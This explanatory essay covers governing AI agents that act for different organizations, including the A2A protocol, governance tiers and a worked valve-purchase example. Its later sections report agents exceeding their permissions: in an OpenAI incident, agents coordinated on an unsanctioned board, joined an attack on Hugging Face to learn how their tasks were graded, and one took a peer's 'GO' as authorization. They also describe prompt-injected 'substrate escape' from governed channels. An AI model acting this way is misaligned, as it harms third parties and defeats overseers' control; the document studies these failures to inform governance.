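# Governing AI agents that work as peers within and across organizations

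## Agents, principals and organizational boundaries

Companies use AI agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and they are starting to let those agents deal with other companies. When a company's purchasing agent writes to a supplier, the reply may now come from the supplier's own agent. Neither agent works for the other, and no manager oversees both. Governing such agents means settling whose rules apply to the exchange, what each agent may agree to, who resolves disagreements and who pays when something goes wrong.

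Most guidance on AI agents starts from a simpler model, in which one person or firm instructs one agent and is responsible for its actions. Economists and lawyers have long used this model. It describes an agent's relation to the party it works for quite well, but is much less useful for understanding the relation between two agents that work for different parties.

### Who works for whom

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a system that runs a language model in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and repeats. A program that sends a reply to a supplier's email, reads the answer and changes its offer is an agent under this definition, but a program that only drafts one reply is not. The software around the model, which the study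 calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back. A firm can build approval checkpoints into the harness only if it runs the harness itself.

The principal is the party for whom an agent acts and to whom the agent is accountable. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) counts people, teams, organizations and automated systems with delegated authority as principals. It seems better to exclude automated systems, because then every chain of delegation ends with a party that can sign a contract or appear in court.

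An agent's principal may not be the party that keeps it running. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls the party that keeps it running the owner, and gives the example of a vendor operating an agent on a customer's behalf. The customer can revoke the agent's authority to act, and the vendor can switch it off. Anyone who needs to stop an agent quickly should know who holds each power.

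This section and later ones use an invented purchase to illustrate the terms. A manufacturer wants 400 valves, and its purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000, or $50 each. A supplier's sales agent may not accept less than $40 each, or $16,000 in total. A carrier's agent books the freight. Any price from $40 to $50 per valve is within both firms' limits, but neither side can see the other's limit.

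These three agents are peers because they interact and none has authority over another. Inside the manufacturer, however, the purchasing agent may assign the comparison of data sheets to a second agent, check the work and order it redone. The purchasing agent is then an orchestrator, meaning an agent that assigns tasks to others under its authority. "Peer" and "orchestrator" describe relations between agents, so one agent can be a peer to some and an orchestrator to others at the same time.

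An organizational boundary is the line past which a governing unit cannot inspect or command agents. The manufacturer's staff can read the purchasing agent's logs and withdraw its permissions, but they learn about the sales agent only from its messages, so the boundary runs between the two agents.

The governing unit can be smaller than a company. Qian and colleagues describe two engineers on one software team, Alice and Bob, each with a coding agent that can edit the whole shared codebase. Alice's agent starts to fix a bug in how two files check whether a login token has expired, while Bob's agent starts to remove duplicated code from those two files and a third. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The edits may cause an ordinary merge conflict, which the version-control software flags, or one agent may silently overwrite the other's work. In the outcome the paper rates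 as worst, the two edits combine into code that looks plausible but is inconsistent.

Alice and Bob have a common boss. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much common governance binds the agents, and they would presumably put this case in the first tier, where one organization governs every agent and can reach all of them. The boss has formal authority over both agents but is not watching them, and two coding agents can do damage long before anyone escalates the problem. Once somebody notices the internal boundary, management can remove it by giving one person authority over both agents, whereas nobody at the manufacturer or the supplier can do the same for the boundary between their firms.

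### The principal-agent problem

A principal delegates because the agent has time, skill or knowledge that the principal lacks, and the same lack makes it hard to judge the agent's work. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. For example, a human buyer at the manufacturer might come back with a price of $49. The buyer may know that another firm sells the valves for $42 and not say so (hidden information). The manufacturer also can't tell from the price whether the buyer haggled for a week or accepted the first offer (hidden action). Both matter because the buyer's interests differ from the manufacturer's. The buyer might, for instance, care more about an easy week or a friendly relationship with a particular supplier than about a lower price.

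The textbook remedy ties pay to results. Suppose the buyer receives a tenth of everything saved below $50 a valve. At $49 the saving is $400 and the bonus $40. At $42 the saving is $3,200 and the bonus $320, so the buyer now has a reason to haggle. But the price also depends on things outside the buyer's control, such as the cost of steel, and the bonus makes the buyer bear that risk. A cautious buyer will want a higher salary in return. Much of the theory is about this tradeoff between stronger incentives and the cost of shifting risk to the agent.

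A bonus is useless with an AI agent, which draws no pay. Hidden action is less of a problem, because the manufacturer can store every message and every use of a tool, although a log of several thousand steps helps only if a person or a program checks it. The agent can still diverge from the manufacturer's interests, but for different reasons than a human buyer would. Reid and colleagues report that current language models fabricate answers, lose track of the task over long contexts, react to small changes in wording and misstate their confidence. An agent that reports $49 as the best available price may have dropped the $42 offer from an earlier page. The manufacturer then overpays by the same $2,800 as it would with a lazy buyer, but needs other remedies: clearer instructions, tighter limits on what the agent may do, checks on its logs and the power to revoke its authority.

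### What changes when two principals' agents meet

A principal can apply those remedies only to its own agent. The manufacturer cannot rewrite the sales agent's instructions, lower its spending limits or read its logs. Qian and colleagues identify three ways in which an exchange with several independent principals differs from an exchange with one.

First, the two firms have no common decision-maker. If two of the manufacturer's own agents disagree about the delivery date, a manager can decide. But if the purchasing agent has recorded a price of $46 with freight included, and the sales agent has recorded $46 without it, no manager has the authority to decide for both firms which record is right. The firms can agree on an answer or, if they made arrangements before the dispute, apply a policy or go to an arbiter that both have accepted.

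The purchasing agent can also place only limited trust in the supplier's agent, which may be faulty or may run under different safety policies or a different tolerance for risk. The supplier's agent may also have an incentive to misreport. If its price floor is $40, it does better for the supplier when the purchasing agent accepts $47 as the floor. Ordinary principal-agent theory treats misreporting as an agent's failure toward its own principal, but here the agent may be serving its principal well by misreporting to the counterparty, at the counterparty's expense.

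Finally, the records are split between the manufacturer, which holds the purchasing agent's log, and the supplier, which holds the sales agent's. Each log contains one side's reasoning and the messages the two agents exchanged. Qian and colleagues want each principal to be able to verify independently what happened, who decided it and on what information. A single principal can do this by keeping good records, but when there are two, each needs the cooperation of the other, which may by then be an opponent.

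Their account is an analysis illustrated with scenarios chosen to fit it, and it does not measure how often such failures occur. But all three differences follow from the definition of the setting, so they would remain even if language models became perfectly reliable, because two agents that faithfully follow opposed instructions can still disagree.

The nearest model in economics is common agency, which B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out in *Common Agency* (1986). In this model, several principals try to influence one agent whose choice affects them all. For example, two appliance makers that sell through the same retailer might each offer it a commission without consulting the other, and the retailer then decides which brand to promote. Bernheim and Whinston found that incentives set separately lead the agent to an efficient choice only when the principals, acting together,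 could have obtained the best possible action for no more than they would have paid if they could observe it. Otherwise, the principals' lack of coordination adds to the loss that already comes from being unable to observe the agent's action.

The common agency model applies to some uses of AI. A travel assistant that plans a holiday for a whole family has several principals with different wishes, as does a booking agent that a marketplace runs for many buyers. In the valve purchase, though, three principals have three agents. A shared agent settles the conflict among its principals, well or badly, whenever it makes a choice, but no single agent's choice does so when each principal has its own agent. In Qian and colleagues' version of the family holiday, three relatives each send an agent, one pressing for camping and another for a boutique hotel, and the agents have to work out the plan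 by talking to each other. Common agency doesn't cover that exchange, because in the model the principals' representatives never meet.

### Two protocols

Agents from different firms can exchange work only if their software uses a common format. Two open protocols are now the usual choices, and each covers a different type of relationship.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to its tools. In the protocol's architecture (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a host application creates one client for each server it uses, and the servers expose tools, data and prepared prompts. The purchasing agent might read the manufacturer's stock levels through one server and file an order through another. The host controls these connections and the security boundary around them. Developers download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month,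 four times as often as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 froze in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A2A's central assumption is that the remote agent is opaque. A client receives a description of the agent, an identifier for the work and the series of states the work passes through, but it cannot see the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

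Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the division of labour between MCP and A2A with a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent reads its own inventory through MCP and asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through A2A. A supplier's agent may discuss the request over several rounds and propose a substitute if the ingredient has run out. Unlike a tool, which has a described input and output, a remote agent can negotiate what the job is.

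### One exchange, step by step

The valve purchase might run as follows under version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

1. The purchasing agent, as client, fetches the sales agent's card. An agent card is a small file, usually at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain, that gives the agent's name, its skills, the addresses at which it accepts requests and the kind of login it requires. A catalogue of agents can also supply the card, or the manufacturer's staff can enter its location by hand.
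2. The manufacturer obtains login credentials from the supplier by some route outside the protocol, and the purchasing agent attaches them to every request. The supplier's server must check them each time.
3. The purchasing agent sends a message that asks for a quote on 400 valves. For a trivial question the sales agent can answer directly. For anything longer it opens a task, gives it a unique identifier and marks it as submitted, then as working.
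4. The request lacks a pressure rating, so the sales agent moves the task to "input required" and attaches a question. The purchasing agent replies under the same task identifier, and work resumes. A similar state, "authorization required", covers the case where the sales agent needs a credential or a human approval before it can go on.
5. Meanwhile the purchasing agent can ask for the status from time to time, hold a connection open for live updates, or register an address to which the supplier's server sends them.
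6. The sales agent marks the task as completed and delivers the quote as an artifact, the protocol's word for a result. The task could also have ended as failed, canceled or rejected.

A finished task accepts no further messages. If the manufacturer wants a better price after the quote arrives, its agent has to open a new task, which it can link to the old one through a shared context identifier. The purchasing agent can ask the supplier's server to cancel a running task, but cancellation is not guaranteed. The sales agent can reject a task at the start or at any later point before it ends.

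### Does A2A assume a single principal?

Qian and colleagues call A2A "single-principal by design". In their view, it serves an orchestrator that assigns tasks to workers under its authority, collects all the results and settles every ambiguity. Two orchestrators of equal standing could not use it to negotiate. They argue that connecting the two anyway only moves the problem up a level, because no one has authority over both. They propose their own protocol, MPAC, for agents that have no common superior.

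The protocol's documents do not support the first half of this claim. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes its users as "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems" and, in an appendix, as agents that collaborate "as peers". The rules fit that description, because an agent can refuse a task whenever it likes and the agent that sent the task can only request its cancellation. An orchestrator with authority over a worker would be unlikely to face either limit. The restaurant that Jones and Blount describe is buying from other companies, so A2A allows an exchange between two principals.

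A2A gives the parties little help when they disagree, and on this point Qian and colleagues have the stronger argument. The specification's eleven operations send messages; read, list, follow and cancel tasks; manage notifications; and fetch a fuller version of the agent card. None of them reports a conflict, names an arbiter or records a joint decision. The second part of Ghumare's builder's guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), identifies other gaps that matter to a firm dealing with strangers, including the lack of a standard registry and of any way to settle payments.

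| What the two firms need | What A2A 1.0 provides | What it leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| To find each other | An agent card in a standard format | Which catalogue to trust, and how to match a free-text skill to a job |
| To know who is behind an agent | An optional field for the provider, and an optional signature on the card | Whether that organization is one to do business with |
| To control access | A login check on every request | What each caller may do, which every server decides for itself |
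| To exchange work | Tasks, states, messages and artifacts | Whether a quote binds the supplier |
| To keep a record | Identifiers for tasks and contexts | Which messages to store, and for how long |
| To settle a disagreement | Nothing beyond further messages, refusal and cancellation | Everything else |

In the row on identity, a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. A fraudulent supplier can also sign its card correctly, so, as Ghumare points out, the client must still decide separately whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key.

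The task records may be incomplete. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the server's side decide which messages go into a task's history, and the client must not rely on any particular message being there unless the two have arranged it separately. In the freight dispute, the deciding message might be one that the sales agent sent while the task was running, and the supplier may no longer have a copy. If only the manufacturer kept one, the supplier has to take the manufacturer's word that it is genuine. The specification recommends but does not require that agents keep audit trails for sensitive operations, and it sets no common format that would let two firms compare them.

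These omissions seem deliberate. A2A's designers kept the core small and left special rules to extensions, which an agent declares on its card and can make compulsory for anyone dealing with it. Jones and Blount give an example from commerce, where one extension structures the checkout and another carries proof that the buyer authorized the payment. The manufacturer and the supplier could add an extension for disputed quotes, but they would have to write it, or find one they both accept, before their agents exchange the first message.

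## Deciding under whose rules the agents will meet

How much the manufacturer and the supplier can arrange in advance depends on their existing relationship. They may have a supply contract, trade on the same platform, or have no relationship before their agents meet. Deciding whose rules apply comes before any decision about credentials, message formats or spending limits, because it determines who can impose such rules and who can only request them.

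### Three tiers of common governance

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers: singular governance, federated governance and open environments. They assign tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. A firm's tier depends on where it lets its agents operate, regardless of how capable the agents are. Each tier also carries the risks of the one before it.

Under singular governance, one organization sets every agent's goals and permissions, controls the medium through which the agents interact, and can stop any of them. The organization trusts the agents because it chose and configured each one itself. An agent rented from a vendor still falls under singular governance, since Reid and colleagues count the firm and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The new risks come from combining agents. If the manufacturer's data-sheet agent misreads a pressure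 rating, the purchasing agent may accept the figure and order 400 unsuitable valves, even though both agents passed their own tests.

Under federated governance, several organizations run their own agents under a shared framework of rules. Each organization can change or stop only its own agents, and the framework governs what passes between agents from different organizations. The manufacturer trusts the supplier's agent because the framework commits the supplier to certain conduct. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a framework for both countries.

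The new risks at this tier come from what other organizations govern. The supplier has its own interests, may use the same words with different meanings, and may ship goods on a mistaken order that the manufacturer cannot reverse alone. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that opaque agents let firms delegate work to each other without exposing their prompts, tools or plans. But opacity in the supplier's agent also makes faults harder to diagnose and liability harder to assign.

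Two teams in one company can also be in the federated tier. Reid and colleagues place internal productivity agents there when they meet across business units that each govern their own agents. Alice and Bob, the engineers whose coding agents edit the same files, are therefore under singular governance only if their boss actually governs both agents. If the boss could govern both but leaves each engineer to set the rules, the system is federated, or possibly has no agreed rules at all.

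In an open environment, agents meet with no common authority. Ordinary contract and fraud law may still apply, but the parties have no agreed arbiter, log or identity system. A firm can restrict its own agents, but anything more requires collective action, such as voluntary standards. The firm has no basis for trusting another agent beyond what it can verify in each case. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as a possible adversary, since a hostile agent can behave well for several exchanges before it cheats. The firm may not know whom the other agent acts for, whether one party is posing as many, or whether the counterparty is an agent at all. Large populations of agents can also produce effects that no participant sees.

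### The valve purchase under two arrangements

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier have a form of federated governance in which a standing supply agreement names an arbiter, requires both firms to keep signed copies of every message, and sets a default that quoted prices include freight unless the quote says otherwise. If the two firms' logs differ on whether $46 includes freight, the arbiter can apply the default to records that both firms agreed to accept.

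Suppose instead that the purchasing agent finds the supplier's agent card through a web search and asks for a quote. The agents, the protocol and the price may be the same, but the exchange takes place in an open environment. There is no agreed default on freight and no arbiter, so if the companies dispute who pays for it, the manufacturer can bargain, absorb the cost or sue.

In an intermediate case, the supplier requires buyers to accept terms of use before it issues a login. Reid and colleagues would still call this federated, with the supplier setting the rules, as long as the supplier can rely on the buyer to follow the terms.

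The first arrangement is incomplete if the carrier never signed the supply agreement. The purchasing agent then has agreed rules for dealing with the sales agent but none for dealing with the carrier's agent. This gap puts the whole purchase at risk, because an error or a malicious instruction from the carrier's agent can spread to the supplier's agent. The two firms should either bring the carrier into the agreement or guard the whole purchase as they would in an open environment.

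### Choosing an arrangement

Putting one party's orchestrator, such as the manufacturer's, in charge allows fast decisions, and only one firm has to build the coordinating software. But the supplier gives up control, and its agent cannot hold a $40 price floor against an orchestrator that can overrule it. The arrangement therefore suits delivery scheduling better than bargaining. It also doesn't create singular governance by itself. If the supplier still configures its own agent and can switch it off, both organizations govern the system and still need a contract specifying who is responsible for a bad instruction.

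A bilateral agreement gives both firms a say. They can fit the terms to their trade, and neither can change them alone, though this also keeps either from quickly fixing a bad rule. Once the agreement is in force, the agents can work at full speed, but the firms must negotiate it first and do the same with every new partner. For 20 firms to all deal with one another, they need 190 bilateral agreements, compared with 20 contracts if they all join one platform. In *Your agents are leaving the building* (2026), Grannis and his Google Cloud colleagues point to decades of outsourcing contracts as models and list what partners should settle: service terms, acceptable risk, shared definitions, joint evaluation, verified identity and who pays.

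A platform spares its members most of this work. The manufacturer signs once, gains access to many suppliers and can use the platform's dispute process. The operator can also see patterns across all participants and suspend an agent that misbehaves. But members depend on an operator that can change fees, search rankings or rules. An operator that runs its own agents on the platform also has a conflict of interest, since no other participant writes the rules. Reid and colleagues treat such agents as one more participant, which seems to understate this conflict. Leaving may also be hard if identities and reputations do not carry over to another platform. The technical design can add to the dependence. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) explains that the BCS protocol coordinates participants through a central service, whereas A2A connects two agents directly and the ANP protocol supports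 decentralized discovery.

A firm can deal with strangers immediately if it restricts its own agent. The manufacturer might give the purchasing agent a tool for requesting quotes but none for signing or paying, and make it follow a fixed procedure. The agent could then quickly collect prices from 50 unknown suppliers, and staff would place the order. The firm keeps full control of its own side because no outsider sets the rules. However, it alone pays to harden the agent and test it against hostile counterparties, and the agent is less useful. The alternative is a general-purpose agent that relies on voluntary public standards, but Reid and colleagues judge that the identity and reputation systems it would need are largely immature.

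Finally, a firm can keep a human on one side, either as the negotiator or as the person who approves what an agent proposes. This requires no new framework, and the human may notice when an offer makes no sense, but it is slow and expensive. Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing-agent company Lio, described a compromise in an interview that 鲍 reported in *a16z对话* (October 2026). At first, in deals of about $10,000 or $20,000, Lio's agent suggests a move in each round and a person approves it. As customers gain confidence, they let the agent negotiate alone and raise its limit, in some cases to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Human engineers stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions.

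Keil also says that large companies didn't use to negotiate purchases below $50,000 because they lacked the staff. The valve order is in that range, so having a person review every round could remove much of the benefit of using an agent to negotiate. This is a vendor's account, but the tradeoff doesn't depend on Lio's figures.

Firms can combine these arrangements. If the manufacturer buys valves every month from the same supplier, a bilateral agreement with human approval above a set amount looks like the best choice, because the firms can spread the cost of the agreement over many orders. For a single order from an unknown firm, a restricted agent with a person concluding the deal would make more sense.

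### The two layers of a shared framework

A shared framework has an agreement layer and an infrastructure layer, whether two firms write it or a platform imposes it. The agreement sets out what the principals owe one another. The infrastructure is the medium through which their agents interact and the technical systems built on it. Each layer is weak without the other, because a clause against orders above $20,000 doesn't stop a faulty agent from sending one, and software that rejects malformed orders doesn't settle who pays when a well-formed order is a mistake.

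The table arranges by subject the contents that Reid and colleagues give for each layer.

| Subject | Agreement layer | Infrastructure layer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Definitions of terms such as "delivery" and "place order" | A common protocol, and message formats that the system enforces |
| Participation | Conditions on how each firm configures its agents | An identity system that links each agent to its principal |
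| Conduct | Obligations, standards of fair dealing and usage limits | Monitored channels, quotas, reputation records and automatic pauses |
| Commitments | Cancellation periods for high-value deals | A structured statement of the terms from both agents, and a delay before a deal takes effect |
| Disputes | Arbiters, rules of evidence and allocation of liability | A tamper-evident log, with each firm signing the records of its own agents |
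| Testing | A duty to take part in joint tests | A shared test environment |
| Incidents | Duties to report, a joint response plan and a map of data flows | Monitoring across all participants, and tags that show where data came from |

Some of these contents are essential. Reid and colleagues define the agreement layer by its obligations, conditions on agents, dispute resolution and allocation of liability. They offer many of the other items as controls to choose according to the stakes. Two firms that trade valves hardly need a reputation system or a way to detect market-wide patterns. They could probably manage with an annex to their supply contract, a common order form, verified identities and a log that neither can secretly alter. They would also have to settle who pays for all this, an item on Grannis's list.

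### What firms have deployed so far

Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that deliberate coordination among agents was rare in mid-2026, even inside companies. The companies had many agents but did not build systems to connect them, apart from coding tools whose main agent starts helpers for parts of a task. Customer-facing systems might pass a query from a general agent to a specialist, often with only one agent active at a time. The conversations covered a selection of firms and could have missed deployments elsewhere.

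Some organizations with a stake in the technology describe wider use. In March 2026, Grannis and his colleagues wrote that enterprise agents already collaborate with the agents of partners and suppliers. The following month, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. Neither account names two firms whose agents deal with each other. A company can also use A2A only internally. Eon, a cloud data company, runs it in production between parts of its internal assistant, according to an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation.

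More recently, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for *We Have All the Cards* and collected 310 public agent cards, fewer than nine per million. The count is better evidence about open environments than about federated ones, because it would miss a supplier that gives its card only to contracted customers. Still, a purchasing agent that searches the open web for A2A suppliers will not find many.

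The best-documented commercial deployments have an agent on one side and mostly people on the other. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, but Reid and colleagues point out that the suppliers' negotiators are human. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for companies such as DHL and Ryder, and the carriers are also largely human. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorize an agent to buy for them. The merchant can recognize that an agent made the purchase but doesn't need its own agent to complete the sale.

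Most examples with agents on both sides are trials. Fujitsu (2025) tested agents for different companies on a virtual version of a supply chain. One agent makes proposals, estimates the other companies' constraints from their agents' answers, and looks for the best plan for the whole chain without seeing their confidential data. Based on the test, transport costs could fall by up to 30%. A larger trial with Rohto Pharmaceutical's supply chain runs from January 2026 to March 2027, but it also simulates real conditions, so it will not show how the agents perform when actual shipments and money depend on them.

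*Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) also relies mainly on simulations. It adds one online run in which agents for three enterprises formed, changed and closed a contract. The run shows that the process can work, but the paper does not estimate how often it would. *When Agents Meet* (2026), by the Salesforce researchers Venkit, Wu and colleagues, describes an evening on which a car buyer's assistant talks to the sales agents of three dealerships. As late as December 4, 2026, the paper placed that evening "in the near future."

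Agents of different principals already meet outside business negotiations. Contributors to the open-source project OpenClaw use their own coding agents to work on one codebase under the project's rules, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues count as federated governance. Moltbook, a social network for agents, is closer to an open environment. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them. Neither case provides much evidence about contracts between firms.

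### How an agent slips into a less governed tier

An exchange that begins under a supply agreement may move outside it. Reid and colleagues describe a failure they call substrate escape, in which a counterparty or something an agent reads induces the agent to act outside the governed medium. This could happen in the valve purchase as follows.

1. The purchasing agent and the sales agent negotiate over the channel that the agreement specifies, where the system checks and logs every message.
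2. The sales agent, which is faulty or under an intruder's control, sends a link to a "final price sheet" at a new address.
3. The purchasing agent follows the link and reaches another agent, which proposes to finish the negotiation there.
4. The two agents settle the price and delivery date outside the log. The second agent may or may not belong to the supplier.

Nobody at the manufacturer decided to deal with a stranger, and its records may contain nothing more unusual than a web request. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs have demonstrated a similar escape. They used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection, and the agent then accepted and answered messages from their own Telegram bot.

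An agent looking for help with a task can also bring an outside agent into the system. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe how an orchestrator can fetch an outside agent's card, read its description and decide to use the agent without human review. If the manufacturer's orchestrator uses an outside agent to compare data sheets, a system that the manufacturer's staff still regard as internal now includes an agent they do not govern.

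An agent built to deal with a person may end up dealing with another agent through the same channel. For example, a supplier's clerk may start using an agent to answer emails from a firm's purchasing agent. Reid and colleagues warn that firms may wrongly classify systems like this as singular governance because they expect a human on the other side. The same mistake could affect the evidence on deployment, since some negotiations that appear to have an agent on only one side may already have agents on both. A separate channel for agents would not solve the problem, because an undeclared agent can use the one meant for humans, and capable agents increasingly pass the tests meant to keep them out.

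The manufacturer can't reliably detect every such change, but it can limit the consequences. It can assume from the start that any outside correspondent may be an agent, restrict the purchasing agent to a list of approved services, and have the surrounding software treat links from counterparties as text that can't open a new connection. Testers should then check whether the agent can reach unapproved services by combining tools, since two tools that are harmless separately may together make this possible. The list will sometimes slow the agent down. If the supplier moves its price sheets to a new domain, the agent has to wait until someone approves the address.

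## Deciding which agents may communicate

A list of approved services limits what an agent can reach outside its organization. The organization also has to decide which agents may exchange messages, including which of its own agents may message each other. It can isolate agents, open named channels between particular agents, or let any agent contact any other.

### What each choice costs

Isolation keeps one agent's mistakes from spreading to others, but it also blocks useful warnings. If Alice's and Bob's coding agents cannot exchange messages, neither can find out that the other is about to edit the same files. Isolated agents may also repeat each other's work.

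*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) measured how much the flow of information matters when agents share a task. In a pilot, groups of eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini worked on complex business problems, and a second model graded the results from 0.25 to 1. In some groups, all the agents chose their roles at once, knowing only who had done what on earlier tasks. These groups averaged 0.503 because agents duplicated each other's roles. Having agents first announce what they intended to do barely helped (0.510), while having a central coordinator assign the roles raised the score to 0.640. The best groups (0.724) worked in a fixed order, and each agent read its predecessors' finished work before choosing what to contribute. With three stronger models and groups of 16, the fixed order scored 12% to 14% higher than the coordinator.

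Agents may therefore get much of the benefit of communicating from a narrow channel that carries finished work in one direction. However, Dochkina's agents all had the same goal. A sales agent might find the manufacturer's price limit in the purchasing agent's finished work.

Named channels let an organization allow the exchanges it wants and block the rest. However, someone has to maintain the list, and an agent with an unforeseen need has to wait for a new channel. Open contact removes the wait and lets agents find help that nobody thought to arrange. But 50 agents form 1,225 possible pairs, too many for staff to assess one by one, and any agent can pass malicious instructions or assign work to any other.

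Named channels seem the best default. Isolation makes sense when the work's value depends on independence, as when two agents separately check the same invoice. Open contact is easiest to justify for agents that cannot spend money, change shared systems or read confidential data.

### Agents that organized without a mandate

OpenAI isolates its agents from each other in most training and evaluation. For some tasks, it provides a collaboration tool that lets agents on the same task delegate work and message each other. In July 2026, it ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. It intended each agent to work alone, but many had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified.

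Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

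This happened under singular governance, since OpenAI ran every agent involved, but it had not put any of them in charge of the others.

The board began when an agent stuck on an impossible task asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent sent the newcomer a file of notes and handed over its work. In its reasoning, the newcomer proposed delegating the work instead of owning all of it. It then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of the work to further agents. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere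 from a sixth to almost half.

Nobody had appointed the coordinator. It did an orchestrator's job, but its only authority was the other agents' willingness to accept assignments. It had inherited the founder's notes and had the budget to keep working, which probably helped. Rival agents led the attack on Hugging Face, including one that had made an important technical advance.

Most agents didn't need an order to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason. Of the 100, 97 hoped to learn how their own tasks would be graded. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. A rule against accepting assignments from peers would have left much of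 the problem in place, because reading the board was enough to lead agents to join.

Some agents did help others at their own expense by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but could give the group information. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them heavily. Before one such experiment, an agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." Other agents described their help as altruistic, or as a contribution to tools that everyone could use.

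OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorized contact to training. Agents that had learned to work together through the approved tool also did so where they had no permission. It also describes an agent that recognized in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. It did not check whether the second agent had authority to extend anyone's permissions, which it did not.

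### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

Agents that share files and accounts can easily interfere with each other, and the agents on the board developed conventions to prevent this. An "owner" was responsible for a shared resource. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait or leave something alone, VETO to object to a proposed action, and STOP to call for an end to an action.

The conventions sometimes worked well. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy, but the group's rule allowed only the owner to write to that location. That agent checked how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown to restoring the file, and restored it when nobody objected. The owner thanked the agent on returning.

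In another case, an agent proposed a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. A third agent found that something had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that another agent's traffic was blocking a queue and that requests to pause had no effect. No agent could enforce a HOLD, so a HOLD protected a resource only from agents that respected it.

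A veto did stop one tactic. An agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and asked the group to approve or veto the idea. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The objecting agent was a leading participant in the attack, so it did not veto the attack itself.

Impersonation led some agents to adopt another convention, signing their messages. Any agent could post under any name, and on July 13 one reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. One agent then published a cryptographic key alongside its name and signed its messages, so others could check whether later messages came from the holder of the same key. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures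 made it harder to take over an established name but, like signed agent cards, did not show whether the key's holder deserved trust or had any right to give orders. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### How reliable the account is

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted. Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of activity on the board. But they had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and those agents made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues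 could not rule out that the model gave them a misleading picture.

The investigation's limits matter most for the account of authority. The investigators searched every transcript for team structures and coordination but did not have time to read much of what they found or to check the labels for agents' motives carefully. An agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour in any case. The investigation mostly covered events between July 7 and July 13, so it left out how the behaviour arose in training and what the agents did afterwards.

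The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 in free model access. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

### Experiments on conventions and roles

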